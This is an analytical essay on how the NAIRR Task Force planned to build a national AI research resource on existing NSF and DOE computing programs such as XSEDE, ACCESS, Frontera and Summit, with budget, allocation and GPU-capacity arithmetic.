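# How the NAIRR Task Force planned to build on existing NSF and DOE computing programs

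## Why the Task Force chose to link existing computing systems

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared national system of computing, data, training and support for AI research in the United States. By 2020, much AI research needed large amounts of data and computing power, which were concentrated in big technology companies, national laboratories and the richer universities. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, to consult the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and set up a task force. The Task Force had to judge whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and propose a roadmap for creating and sustaining it. Congress required the roadmap to cover nine topics, including ownership, governance, security, privacy and the capabilities of a shared computing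 system.

The Task Force began work in June 2021 with twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. It held eleven public meetings, consulted 65 experts and twice asked the public for comments. In May 2022 it published an interim report with preliminary recommendations. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) followed in January 2023 and set out the full plan, with a timetable, a budget and a draft bill. The Task Force could only make recommendations, and building anything would require money from Congress and the cooperation of several agencies.

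The Task Force's main design decision was to make the NAIRR a federation rather than one machine or data center. A federation is a set of separately run systems that follow common rules, so that a researcher can reach them as one service. Universities, national laboratories and companies, called resource providers, would supply the computing, data or training. An Operating Entity, an organization outside the government, would run the service from day to day without owning most of the machines.

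The government already paid for a good deal of research computing. XSEDE, an NSF program, coordinated access to NSF-funded supercomputers until ACCESS took over that work in September 2022. CloudBank, also an NSF program, gives researchers a single portal to commercial clouds such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Frontera, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin, was NSF's leadership-class system, a machine for problems that smaller supercomputers cannot handle. The Department of Energy (DOE) had even larger supercomputers at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne.

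### The case for reuse

The NAIRR Task Force called these systems, along with the networks, data, software and training programs around them, the "fabric" of American research cyberinfrastructure. Cyberinfrastructure is the field's word for computers, data stores, networks and software, and the experts who run them. The Task Force wrote that to succeed, the NAIRR had to use this fabric and add to it where it fell short. The whole plan depends on that claim, but the Task Force did not argue for it or consider how a NAIRR separate from the existing systems might perform.

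The premise that the NAIRR would use existing systems goes back at least to February 2022, when a working group on technical integration presented its draft ideas to the full Task Force. Its slides for the NAIRR Task Force's *Meeting #5* (2022) listed the use of current and planned federal systems under "Design assumptions." The group's membership may help explain this. One of its four members was Dan Stanzione, executive director of the center that houses Frontera, and people who run shared supercomputers probably favor sharing them. They also know whether sharing works, and the group judged the linking of separate computing systems to be "mature." It offered XSEDE and the Open Science Grid, which pools computing from many institutions, as models to copy. It thought the linking of the other resources the NAIRR would offer (data collections, AI testbeds and computing devices outside the data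 center) was less mature.

The Task Force had a good argument that linking existing systems would be faster, but its strength is clear only once the timetable is pieced together. The government would take twelve months to choose the Operating Entity. Ideally, the agencies would invite proposals from resource providers within another six months, and the service would open to researchers three months after that, in month 21. Three months is too short to run a competition for a supercomputer, buy the winner and install it, so the opening depended on machines that already existed. The NAIRR Task Force accepted that new AI systems might come into use later. It also expected an early start to bring feedback from users while there was still time to act on it. An optional pilot on existing systems could have begun even sooner.

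The Task Force also reasoned that AI hardware develops fast and can quickly become outdated. This is true, and it is a reason to buy hardware in stages, since a facility that spent its whole hardware budget in the first year would be running six-year-old processors at the end of the sixth. But it is little reason to reuse existing machines, which are already older than new ones when the service opens.

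Another reason was that the agencies had different missions. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force observed that no single agency is responsible for the nation's AI capability, in which DOE, NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the National Institute of Standards and Technology all had a stake. The Task Force feared that if one agency managed everything, it would put its own mission first, and researchers who depended on the others would lose out. The final report repeats this argument and adds a precedent, the national facilities for research with synchrotron X-rays, neutrons and high magnetic fields. One agency is responsible for the core of each facility, while other agencies, companies and institutions help pay for the experimental stations around it. Federation fits this pattern well, because each agency can fund systems close to its own mission and still share them. Strictly,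 though, the argument supports having several funders under common rules, not necessarily linking existing systems, because the agencies could have bought only new machines.

The remaining reason is economy. According to the interim report, the NAIRR did not need to duplicate systems that were already available and able to serve its users. This is sensible to the extent that those systems had spare capacity.

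### One new facility, federal partners or commercial clouds

For the February 2022 meeting, staff of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which supported the Task Force, compared three ways to obtain computing. Their slides were advice to the Task Force, not its position.

| Option | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The NAIRR builds its own systems | More control over designs and policies; perhaps competitive on cost in the longer term | Slower to launch; costlier in the near term; slower to take up new technology; needs a large expert staff; responsible for its own security |
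| The NAIRR partners with federally funded systems | Lower cost in the near term; shorter launch time; leadership-class machines available; established infrastructure | Slower to take up new technology; may need to expand to serve old and new demand together |
| The NAIRR partners with commercial clouds | Lower cost in the near term; shorter launch time; quicker to take up new technology; experience useful in later careers | Tied to the sellers' products and prices; deepens reliance on companies; terms on intellectual property may need detailed negotiation |

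The staff's comparison included no dollar figures and doesn't settle which option would cost least. The staff thought federal systems and commercial clouds would both be cheaper at first than NAIRR-owned machines, but that the difference might disappear over time. Long-term cost mattered because Congress had asked for a plan to sustain the resource as well as start it. The staff judged the clouds better at keeping up with new technology, a weakness of both existing federal systems and a new facility. The advantages of federal systems over the clouds were access to leadership-class machines and less dependence on private sellers.

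The Task Force chose a mixture of computing systems instead of a single kind. The working group's sketch of the NAIRR, in the slides for the same Task Force meeting, already combined campus, agency and cloud systems with a new production cluster and a new prototype, all reached through one interface. The final plan kept this mixture, and it is the only arrangement with a cost estimate. The final report has no estimate for a single new facility or for a NAIRR that bought all its computing from cloud companies, so the claim that reusing existing systems saves money is plausible but untested.

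The alternatives in the interim report are about who should manage the NAIRR. Any of the managers considered could have run either linked existing systems or a new facility. The NAIRR Task Force considered a single agency, an office shared by several agencies, a university, a consortium and a federally funded research center. It noted that federal contracting rules can make an agency slow, and that a consortium can move quickly but has to deal with its members' conflicts of interest. It settled on an independent body outside the government and left the legal form open.

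The Task Force received 84 responses to its first request for public comment, in 2021, and about two dozen to its second, on the interim report. The 2021 respondents included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing, and Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, two of DOE's national laboratories. The final report lists the respondents and links to their letters but does not set out their arguments or the Task Force's replies, so readers cannot tell whether the comments changed the Task Force's mind about reusing existing systems.

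### Why the plan still needed new machines

The existing systems did not have room. In working out its budget, the NAIRR Task Force allowed for "known oversubscription of about 125 percent" on one agency's systems, meaning that researchers were requesting more time than the systems could provide. A common portal makes these systems easier to find and use, but it adds no computing capacity, so any time given to new AI users comes out of other users' allocations. Staff had warned in February 2022 that federal systems might have to expand. The interim report in May included a similar warning that the NAIRR would probably need its own funding to expand what the agencies already had.

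The Task Force planned to start with existing systems while also investing in new ones. In the first round of funding, the agencies would invite owners of existing systems to join without extra money, and would also pay for expansion at selected centers. Later rounds would buy new systems for AI, at new or existing sites. A new round would start every two years and cost $750 million, with each award lasting up to six years. Once three rounds were in service, about a third of the resources could be replaced or updated every two years while the rest kept running. With at least six awards per round, the NAIRR would then have at least 18 resource providers.

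The Task Force hoped for full computing capacity near the end of the second year, but by then the agencies would have paid for only one of the three rounds. Existing systems, which were already full, would have had to supply the difference.

The three rounds would give resource providers $2.25 billion over six years, roughly 85 percent of the total. The Operating Entity would cost another $370 million and outside evaluation $30 million, bringing the total to $2.65 billion, which the Task Force gave as about $2.6 billion.

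Much of that 85 percent would not buy hardware. From the experience of other federally funded computing operations, the NAIRR Task Force took the rule that a system's yearly running costs should not exceed 20 percent of its purchase price. Suppose a machine costs *A*. Then:

- six years of running costs, at 0.2*A* a year, come to 1.2*A*;
- the whole award comes to *A* + 1.2*A* = 2.2*A*;
- the purchase is 1/2.2 of the award, or about 45 percent, and running costs are the other 55 percent.

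For the Task Force's maximum award of $200 million, this means about $90 million for the machine and $110 million for running costs such as staff, maintenance and power. This 45/55 split assumes that providers spend the most the rule allows on running costs. If those costs were 15 percent a year, the machine's share would rise to about 53 percent.

If every award followed the 45/55 split, about $340 million of each $750 million round would go to equipment, or about $1 billion over all three rounds. The actual total would probably be lower because training providers, for example, buy almost no equipment.

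### Where the $2.6 billion came from

The NAIRR Task Force started with one agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. After adjusting for oversubscription, it concluded that meeting the demand would have cost over $1 billion. That money would have served about 19,000 users on some 2,300 projects, which were supported by about $6 billion in federal research funding. This works out to about $53 million of computing per 1,000 users, or about $169 million per $1 billion of research funding.

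The report does not include the original spending, and the adjustment is ambiguous. The agency spent about $800 million if "125 percent" means that requests came to 1.25 times the supply, or about $450 million if it means that requests exceeded the supply by 125 percent. The Task Force then went from the $1 billion to its own budget of $2.25 billion by allowing for rapid growth in AI research and adding estimates for data, software and training. It did not show the arithmetic for this step, so its budget is partly a matter of judgment.

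At the historical rate of $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people. This follows the Task Force's assumption that an average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of advanced systems. It is an overestimate, since the same money also had to pay for data and training. Yet the Task Force also described a steady state in which 150,000 researchers and students would each have 1,000 hours a year on a server with four graphics processors (GPUs). Serving that many users would cost about $8 billion at the historical rate. The budget allows only $15,000 for each of them over six years, compared with $53,000 per user in the estimate used to set the budget.

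In note 54 to its budget, the Task Force states that the figures are in 2022 dollars and leave out inflation and any fall in GPU prices, but it does not name the agency or describe the method there. The agency may be NSF, since its supercomputers serve so many fields, but this is a guess.

Cheaper hardware could close part of the gap in practice, but the note rules it out as an explanation for the Task Force's figures. Assuming that most of the 150,000 would be students with light needs doesn't help much, because 1,000 hours is about six weeks of continuous use on a substantial server. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, since the first round, a third of the money, was meant to serve 50,000 people, which is again $15,000 each. Existing systems might have met the rest of the demand, but the Task Force gave no figure for their contribution.

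The smaller figure fits better with what the Task Force knew about the size of the field. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force expected "tens of thousands of users" and cited a count of just over 20,000 active AI researchers in the country. An analysis for the final report found about 14,600 researchers at American institutions with five or more AI publications between 2016 and 2021, and about 405,000 with at least one. At the historical rate, $2.25 billion would cover the regular publishers almost three times over but only about a tenth of the wider group, far too little to include the newcomers and students whom Congress and the Task Force wanted to bring into the field. At the Task Force's own rate, serving 150,000 people would have cost another $5 billion to $6 billion.

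## How XSEDE and ACCESS shaped access, allocation and support

Researchers had been sharing supercomputers at different sites for years before the Task Force met. From 2011, NSF paid for XSEDE (the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment) to coordinate this sharing. NSF bought the machines for universities through separate competitions, and XSEDE, led from the University of Illinois, handled applications, logins, records and advice. Much of what the Task Force proposed for users, including the single login and the review panel, follows this model.

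### What XSEDE did for a researcher

A researcher started at the XSEDE website, which described the machines and their software. A newcomer could submit a short form and a description of the project to request a Startup allocation, which was enough to try out a machine. XSEDE staff decided on these requests as they came in. Anyone who needed more time wrote a Research request, which had to estimate the hours required and show that the program ran efficiently. A committee of scientists judged these requests four times a year.

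After a project received its hours, its members could sign in once to reach every machine on which they had time. The computing centers reported usage to XSEDE, which kept a running balance for each project. XSEDE also offered a help desk and training courses, and for harder problems it lent specialists who could work with a research team for months. On many campuses, volunteers called Campus Champions helped colleagues get started.

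*Range of Operational Models* (2016), a chapter of a National Academies study on NSF computing, reported that XSEDE had made significant progress in bringing in women and minority researchers, including as project leaders. It also reported that researchers faced "double jeopardy" because a scientist who had won a grant through peer review could then have to persuade a second committee to provide computer time for the same work. The second committee asked whether the team could use the machine efficiently, but there was little checking afterward of whether the team had done so.

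The second review also rationed scarce computing time. If the Task Force's oversubscription figure was for NSF, the agency's machines could meet either 80 or 44 percent of requests, depending on how the figure is read.

### What ACCESS changed

When ACCESS replaced XSEDE in September 2022, NSF split the work among five awards. Four went to separate teams for allocations, user support, operations and usage measurement, and the fifth funded a coordination office.

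ACCESS also made it easier to apply. It has four tiers, and larger requests require longer applications. Explore requires only a short description, and Discover requires one page. Accelerate requires up to three pages and a review by experts, while Maximize requires up to ten pages and a review by a panel that meets twice a year. Successful projects receive credits, which they exchange for time on specific machines. A researcher with modest needs can therefore avoid a panel and try one machine before committing to another.

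### The portal and the software behind it

The NAIRR Task Force wanted a portal where users could sign in once, find machines and data, submit jobs, share an allocation with their team and see all their usage in one account. Experienced users could connect to a machine directly instead.

A portal like this depends on background tools that confirm a user's identity to every site, publish what each machine offers, move files and collect usage records. ACCESS already had many of these tools, and the NAIRR Task Force asked the Operating Entity to evaluate them "for possible adoption." The Operating Entity could also hire a company to build the portal.

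Caution made sense because XSEDE had mainly linked supercomputers, while the NAIRR also had to link data collections, AI testbeds and commercial clouds. NAIRR accounts would have to combine hours on university machines with cloud services priced in dollars, which is probably why the Task Force asked for spending alerts.

For evaluation, the Task Force wanted the Operating Entity to trace the economic effects of NAIRR research through government and private records. It cited the example of the Institute for Research on Innovation and Science at the University of Michigan, which had studied XSEDE this way.

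### Why protected data needed a separate zone

The NAIRR Task Force proposed two zones with different levels of protection, each with its own uniform rules. NAIRR-Open, where convenience mattered most, would follow practices for open research developed by ACCESS, the Open Science Grid and the National Research Platform, which links computing at many universities. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, such as health records and confidential government files.

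Putting everything under the stricter rules would have been expensive to run. The NAIRR Task Force noted that systems for open data have much lower overhead costs and need less demanding legal agreements. In its interim report, it also warned that requiring full approval under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, could keep potential resource providers from joining.

In the secure zone, reviewers would approve both the project and the people working on it. Researchers would sign agreements, complete training and work in a monitored setting, with controls on what they could take out. A specialized resource provider would run the zone and obtain any formal authorization the data owner required. The Task Force named no XSEDE or ACCESS precedent for this part of the design. It expected the NAIRR to open with public data only, because the legal work on sensitive data would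 take longer.

It is unclear whether the two zones would share a portal. The NAIRR Task Force's working group on security listed this as an open question in February 2022. In one passage of the final report, users reach protected data through the same portal they use for computing, but another passage mentions a separate NAIRR-Secure portal.

### How an applicant would get computing time

Under the NAIRR Task Force's plan, a lecturer at a small college who wanted to teach a course on neural networks would first complete training on privacy and civil rights, then fill in a simple form to confirm eligibility and describe the project. The Operating Entity's staff would decide in less than two weeks. The award would be worth about $1,000. It would typically last a year and could be renewed.

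The Task Force thought $1,000 would be enough for one class for a semester. Its plan budgets $375 million a year for resource providers, which at steady state would supply about 150 million node-hours a year (hours on a server with four GPUs), or about $2.50 per node-hour. At that price, $1,000 buys 400 node-hours, or ten for each student in a class of 40. The actual number of hours is probably lower, because the plan budgeted less than a third of the historical cost per user.

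If the lecturer then began a research project that needed more time, they would submit a full proposal with an estimate of the computing needed and details of any funding. A panel would meet every three months and could accept, reduce or reject the request, or send the applicant to a different machine. AI work is hard to estimate in advance, so projects could later ask for more time, draw some of it early or transfer credits from another account.

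Under the third route, a participating agency could attach NAIRR credits to a research grant, up to a cap that the Operating Entity would enforce. The cap could depend on how much AI research the agency supported, what it contributed to the NAIRR and how many requests it received.

| | XSEDE | ACCESS | Task Force plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small requests | Startup: short form, staff decision | Explore: short description; Discover: one page | Startup: simple form, staff decision in under two weeks |
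| Larger requests | Research: full proposal, panel four times a year | Accelerate: up to three pages, expert review; Maximize: up to ten pages, panel twice a year | Research: full proposal, panel four times a year |
| What a project receives | Time on named machines | Credits to exchange for machine time | Credits priced from the cost of computing or storage |
| Researchers with a grant | Separate request for computing | Separate request for computing | Agency may attach credits to the grant |
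| Coordination | One main award | Five awards | One Operating Entity |

The credits resemble those in ACCESS, but the rest of the peer-review route, including the names Startup and Research, is closer to XSEDE. The plan has no equivalent of ACCESS's middle tiers. A researcher who needed $5,000 of computing would have to write a full proposal and wait for the quarterly panel, unless an agency supplied the credits. This is a serious gap in a system meant to bring in newcomers, though the Operating Entity could have closed it by raising the startup limit.

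Attaching credits to grants is the plan's best solution to double jeopardy. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force had said that researchers with federal funding should not have to submit another proposal. The final plan is less firm, since agencies could attach credits to grants, run a separate process or send their researchers to the Operating Entity's panel. Some grant holders would therefore still face a second review.

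The plan also included two smaller routes to resources. The Operating Entity's leaders would control 5 to 10 percent of the resources for use in emergencies such as a pandemic. Users could buy time beyond their free allocation if there was spare capacity, and the income would help pay for more capacity.

### Who would run the federation

The division of labor also came largely from XSEDE. The Operating Entity would run the portal, the help desk and the panels, and set the rules for connecting machines. Resource providers would run the machines, write training materials for them and give users technical support. But the Operating Entity would have more influence over the machines than XSEDE had. It would help write the funding competitions, set security standards and recommend when to add or retire a system. A provider that performed poorly would go on probation and could eventually lose its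 place.

The National Academies had criticized NSF for choosing the hosts of its machines through irregular, "winner take all" competitions, which discouraged universities and laboratories from working together and rewarded proposals designed to win. The Task Force planned regular funding rounds with several awards each, so applicants could predict the timing and those who lost could soon try again. Providers would still compete for money while having to cooperate on a shared service.

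The NAIRR Task Force proposed that agencies oversee the Operating Entity through "cooperative stewardship," a term from a 1999 National Research Council study of the X-ray, neutron and magnet facilities that the Task Force used as its precedent. The agency responsible for the core, called the steward, would pay for the Operating Entity and house a small office to supervise it. Other agencies would pay for many of the computers and data services. A Steering Committee of senior officials from all the participating agencies would set strategy and choose resource providers.

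The comparison is imperfect because the NAIRR's partners would depend less on the steward than a synchrotron's partners do. An experimental station at a synchrotron is useless without the beam from the core, but a supercomputer works without the NAIRR portal. The NAIRR's partners would also own the expensive equipment, and an agency could leave the Steering Committee at a review held every three years. If the agencies lost interest, the steward would have little power to hold the federation together unless Congress attached conditions to their funding.

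The interim report put a board of governors over the Operating Entity. The Task Force later dropped the board because a board and a Steering Committee could give the Operating Entity conflicting orders.

### Why the majority chose NSF

The NAIRR Task Force recommended NSF as the steward, or "administrative home," by majority opinion. It gave no vote count and did not explain the minority's view. The majority argued that NSF already funded computer science and most other fields, had experience with AI research and training, and had run computing services for a broad community of researchers. These relationships would let the NAIRR start quickly. NSF's commitment to widening participation also fit the NAIRR's purpose.

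XSEDE's record supports this choice, since NSF's computing program had long served researchers funded by every federal research agency. But in 2016 the National Academies found that coordination of computing within NSF was "somewhat informal and ad hoc." NSF often rotated program officers and started new programs, which suited research but was often "debilitating" for infrastructure. The Task Force did not address this criticism in its case for NSF. One of its co-chairs, Manish Parashar, headed the NSF office responsible for advanced computing, so the Task Force knew the agency's strengths well but was not a disinterested judge of them.

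### Could newcomers use a federation?

A student using a single login would still have to deal with differences between computing centers. One center might have a long queue, another unfamiliar chips, and a third the wrong version of a program. The users the NAIRR most wanted to attract would be the least able to cope with these differences. A company's cloud service or a single new facility could offer a more uniform experience.

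The NAIRR Task Force's main technical solution was a standard software environment in a container, a package that holds a program together with the other software it needs. Every resource provider would support the container, so a user could move work from one machine to another with few changes. This solves much of the software problem, but it doesn't shorten queues and is less help with unusual hardware, which the Task Force wanted at least one provider to offer from the start. The Task Force planned to address queues by evaluating providers on measures that included waiting times.

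Data is harder to move than software. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force estimated that a terabyte, a plausible size for an AI training set, takes several hours to cross a regional research network but one to ten minutes to cross the network inside a computer center. To save time, the Task Force planned to keep data near the machines where possible, but users whose data is stored at one center cannot switch to another as easily when the queue is long.

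For other help, newcomers would rely on a central help desk, courses for beginners and more advanced users, and support staff at each provider. The Operating Entity would have $15 million a year for training and user support, or $100 for each of the 150,000 users in the steady state. That amount leaves little room for the months of individual help that XSEDE's specialists could give, though the providers' own staff would add to it. The interim report had warned that a support center might have too few staff to help with problems specific to one field, such as genome analysis.

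The timetable made things harder for the first users, because the NAIRR Task Force required a portal, user support and a working allocation system at launch but planned to add the common software "soon after."

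## What NSF supercomputers, DOE laboratories and commercial clouds could supply

In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force suggested a rough division of work among the computers behind the portal. Machines bought by the government would run the largest single jobs, and commercial clouds would handle large numbers of ordinary ones, since a customer can rent more or fewer servers from day to day.

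### Frontera and its successor

Frontera was the largest machine NSF could have offered in 2023. NSF awarded $60 million for it, and it opened in 2019 as the fifth-fastest supercomputer in the world. NSF wanted it for simulations of phenomena such as storms, earthquakes and black holes, so nearly all of it consisted of about 8,000 servers with two Intel processors each and no GPUs. Its GPU section had 90 servers with 360 NVIDIA Quadro RTX 5000s, which were designed for workstations. A companion system, Longhorn, added just over 400 V100s, NVIDIA's data-center GPU of the time. AI researchers could prepare data or train small models on Frontera, but it was poorly suited to training large ones.

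The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) allocated time on Frontera through its own competition, separate from XSEDE's quarterly panel. The competition was mainly for teams that could show they needed a machine of that size. A smaller track let less experienced teams test their programs and scale them up.

The text of the Task Force's final report refers to leadership computing facilities only in general and does not name Frontera or DOE's Summit and Frontier. The interim report's chapter on computing is no more specific. The Task Force explained there that technology changed too fast to recommend particular products. Frontera's visible link to the plan is Dan Stanzione, the Task Force member who directs TACC. Leaving out the names was reasonable, but the plan also never compares the capacity of existing machines with the amount of computing promised.

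Horizon, Frontera's successor, suits AI much better. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) announced the purchase of more than 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs for Horizon. Dell Technologies, which supplies the servers, puts the machine's speed at 300 petaflops, or 300 million billion calculations a second. According to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), scientific programs will run 15 to 20 times as fast as on Frontera, and AI programs at least 100 times as fast. Before Horizon, TACC had only about 1,000 GPUs across all its systems, which serve some 40,000 users a year, according to Schopf's *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (2026).

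Horizon is only now coming into use. TACC has given both spring 2026 and fall 2026 as the start of production, which suggests a delay. According to TACC's *Horizon User Guide*, early users got access on November 17, 2026, with full production still to come. A further section with 8,000 NVIDIA Vera processors should follow this winter. According to *Horizon System Now Accepting Early Operation*, TACC is inviting only large requests for now, so newcomers will have to wait for the smaller and startup allocations it promises later.

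The Next Platform's *TACC's "Horizon" Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science* asks why NSF's flagship center does not get an exascale machine, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. DOE already had one when the Task Force finished its work.

### DOE's machines and who could use them

DOE has leadership computing facilities at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne near Chicago. Oak Ridge's Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2018 to 2020, had 27,648 V100 GPUs. Its successor, Frontier, reached exascale in 2022 with 37,632 AMD MI250X GPUs. Both machines could train large neural networks because GPUs did most of their calculating. Frontier was harder for beginners because most AI software was developed on NVIDIA chips and often needed adjusting for AMD's.

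A 2004 law opened DOE's leadership machines to outside researchers through competitive review. Applicants had several ways in:

- **INCITE** gave out about 60 percent of the time, in any field of science. Applicants had to show that they needed a leadership machine. The yearly call closed in June and the winners started in January.
- **The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge** gave out another 20 to 30 percent, also once a year, with more weight on DOE's own mission, such as energy research.
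- **Directors' discretionary time** made up the rest. The laboratories took short applications all year, mostly from teams preparing for one of the larger competitions.

The NAIRR Task Force wanted to leave arrangements like these in place. Under its plan, a NAIRR researcher who wanted to use a government-owned system would go through that system's existing approval process. Universities generally own the machines that NSF pays for, so this rule would mainly affect the national laboratories.

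The rule's scope is unclear. It may cover only the checks a laboratory makes before opening an account, such as confirming a user's identity and employer. In that case newcomers would face some delay and paperwork. But if it also covers decisions about who gets computing time, the NAIRR's two-week and quarterly reviews would have little effect at Oak Ridge. A researcher who just missed the INCITE deadline in June 2023 would have had to wait until January 2025 to start.

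The broader reading would also leave DOE's priorities in place. A project to test hiring software for bias might do very well in a NAIRR review and still lose computing time to a fusion simulation. That is fair, since DOE bought the machines for its own mission. DOE could have avoided the conflict by reserving a block of time for the NAIRR, but the plan did not require this. The NAIRR Task Force had asked agencies to share their systems when "resources and funding permit."

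### Renting from the clouds

CloudBank helped researchers use commercial clouds. The San Diego Supercomputer Center ran it with the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley. Applicants to certain NSF programs could request cloud computing as part of a grant. NSF sent that money to CloudBank instead of the applicant's university, so the university did not deduct overhead from it.

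The researcher then used a campus login to open accounts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or IBM, all drawing on one balance. CloudBank paid the companies and showed the combined spending in its portal. A project leader could divide the balance among students and set limits, and CloudBank sent warnings as the money ran down.

The limits matter because a forgotten cloud server keeps incurring charges until somebody turns it off, whereas a faulty supercomputer job stops once it has used its allotted hours. Cloud companies can also take a day to report charges, so a warning may come after the money is spent.

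The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began its STRIDES program in 2018 by negotiating discounts on cloud computing with Google and Amazon, and later Microsoft. NIH-funded scientists could then buy computing at the lower prices, usually with their own grant money, and get training and technical help. The program's managers were the first outside experts to brief the Task Force, in July 2021.

The NAIRR Task Force named CloudBank and STRIDES as ways to bring commercial clouds into the NAIRR, and wanted the Operating Entity to negotiate at least one discounted contract of its own.

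### The dispute over cost and dependence

The plan budgeted about $2.50 an hour for a server with four GPUs. Amazon's list price in early 2023 was $12.24 an hour for a server with four V100s and about $16 for four of the newer A100s, so even the older chips would have needed a discount of about 80 percent to fit the budget. Large customers do pay much less than list price, but $2.50 was probably too low for any supplier.

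Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) had already made a similar comparison in *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), which found that renting GPUs from Amazon would cost several times as much over five years as owning a machine like Summit. The result depends on keeping the machine busy, since only an owner pays for idle hours, but the big research machines were rarely idle. HAI still wanted the government to pay for cloud credits at first, because researchers could use them right away, while testing publicly owned computing for the longer term. HAI's co-director, Fei-Fei Li, was a member of the Task Force, whose plan took much the same approach.

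The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two groups that study technology's effects on society, were more critical. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), their joint response to the first request for comments, they argued that a NAIRR built on rented clouds would strengthen the companies whose dominance it was supposed to offset. Public money would go to those companies, and researchers would come to depend on their infrastructure. The two groups also questioned whether wider access to large-scale computing would make AI more democratic.

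The critics' objection to rented clouds is strong against a NAIRR that uses nothing else, but weaker against the Task Force's mixture, especially with a standard container that lets users move their programs elsewhere. Public ownership only partly answers the objection, because even Horizon, which is publicly owned, gets its GPUs from NVIDIA and will get its Vera processors there too. Their deeper objection, that computing may be the wrong thing to widen access to, applies to every option the Task Force considered, and the final report does not answer it directly. The critics were heard when danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, briefed the Task Force in December 2021, but Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud, had a vote on it.

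The best case for the clouds is flexibility. A teacher can rent 40 GPUs for a three-hour class and stop paying when it ends.

Commercial clouds also hold a good deal of federal data. The NAIRR Task Force pointed to more than 36 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) of NIH genetic sequence data on two of them, and 10 petabytes of weather and environmental data on three. Copying the NIH collection over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 11 months, so it makes sense to do the computing where the data is. The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to extend this approach.

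But this also increases dependence on cloud companies, which usually charge customers to move their own data out. At Amazon's usual list price of about nine cents a gigabyte, moving a terabyte costs $90, or 9% of a $1,000 startup award.

### How many GPUs the plan needed

The NAIRR Task Force set an initial target of 48 to 60 million node-hours, enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each. If this is a yearly figure, as the rest of the plan implies, the arithmetic is simple:

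- a year has 8,760 hours, so the target equals about 5,500 to 6,800 servers running without pause;
- with four GPUs in each server, that is about 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs;
- if repairs and gaps between jobs left the servers idle 15 percent of the time, it would take about 26,000 to 32,000.

The Task Force did not specify a type of GPU, but it seems to have assumed V100s. It calculated that the same capacity could instead serve 25,000 people and up to 40 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. This leaves about 25 million node-hours for the teams, or 2.5 million GPU-hours each. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ calculations, so each GPU would have to average about 35 trillion a second. That is typical of a V100, while an A100 could do three or four times as much. However, the Task Force may have assumed faster GPUs and allowed each team several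 attempts.

If so, V100s are a fair unit for comparing the machines. The last column below gives the number of V100s equivalent to each system's GPUs, based on peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI.

| System | GPUs | Equivalent in V100s |
|---|---|---|
| Initial NAIRR target | 22,000 to 27,000 | 22,000 to 27,000 |
| Frontera with Longhorn | About 800 | About 700 |
| Summit | 27,648 | 27,648 |
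| Frontier | 37,632 | About 115,000 |
| Horizon | More than 4,000 | About 80,000 |

Comparing peak speeds is useful, although it overstates what the newer machines can do, because programs seldom reach peak speed and also depend on memory and networks. NSF's leadership-class system could have supplied about 3 percent of the initial target. Summit could have met all of it, but only if DOE had turned away all other users. Because Summit's schedule was full, a tenth of its capacity would have been a generous contribution, yet it would have covered only 10 to 13 percent of the target.

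Summit was also near the end of its life. The NAIRR would have opened around October 2024 on the Task Force's timetable, and Oak Ridge shut Summit down that November. Frontier had far more computing power, but it was meant to take over Summit's work.

Horizon supports the case for buying new machines in stages. Its roughly 4,000 GPUs can in theory do the work of about 80,000 V100s, close to the Task Force's steady-state target of 140 to 180 million node-hours. But Horizon has to serve every field of science that NSF supports, and AI researchers now want to run much larger models than they did in 2023.

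### A machine for trillion-parameter models

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs in one place, joined by a very fast network, so 5,000 servers scattered among 18 providers could not do it. The NAIRR Task Force therefore asked separately for at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The machine could be new or existing, and the Task Force preferred, but did not require, that it be ready at launch. The Task Force's draft bill required a large machine-learning supercomputer but did not specify a size.

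A trillion parameters was a sensible round number at the time. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and in 2021 Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had each announced a model with more than 1.6 trillion. But both of these larger models used only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so they needed much less computing than if they had used them all.

The amount of training text matters as much as the number of parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. For a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters every time, this gives very different answers:

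- With the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3, training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. At 30 percent of peak speed, that is about 20 days on all of Summit or a week on all of Horizon.
- With 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is nearly four years on Summit or 15 months on Horizon.

So Summit met the requirement under the first assumption but fell far short under the second. The Task Force should have specified an amount of computing. Frontier was a more plausible candidate. In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers showed that 3,072 of its GPUs could train a trillion-parameter model efficiently, though they did not train the model to completion.

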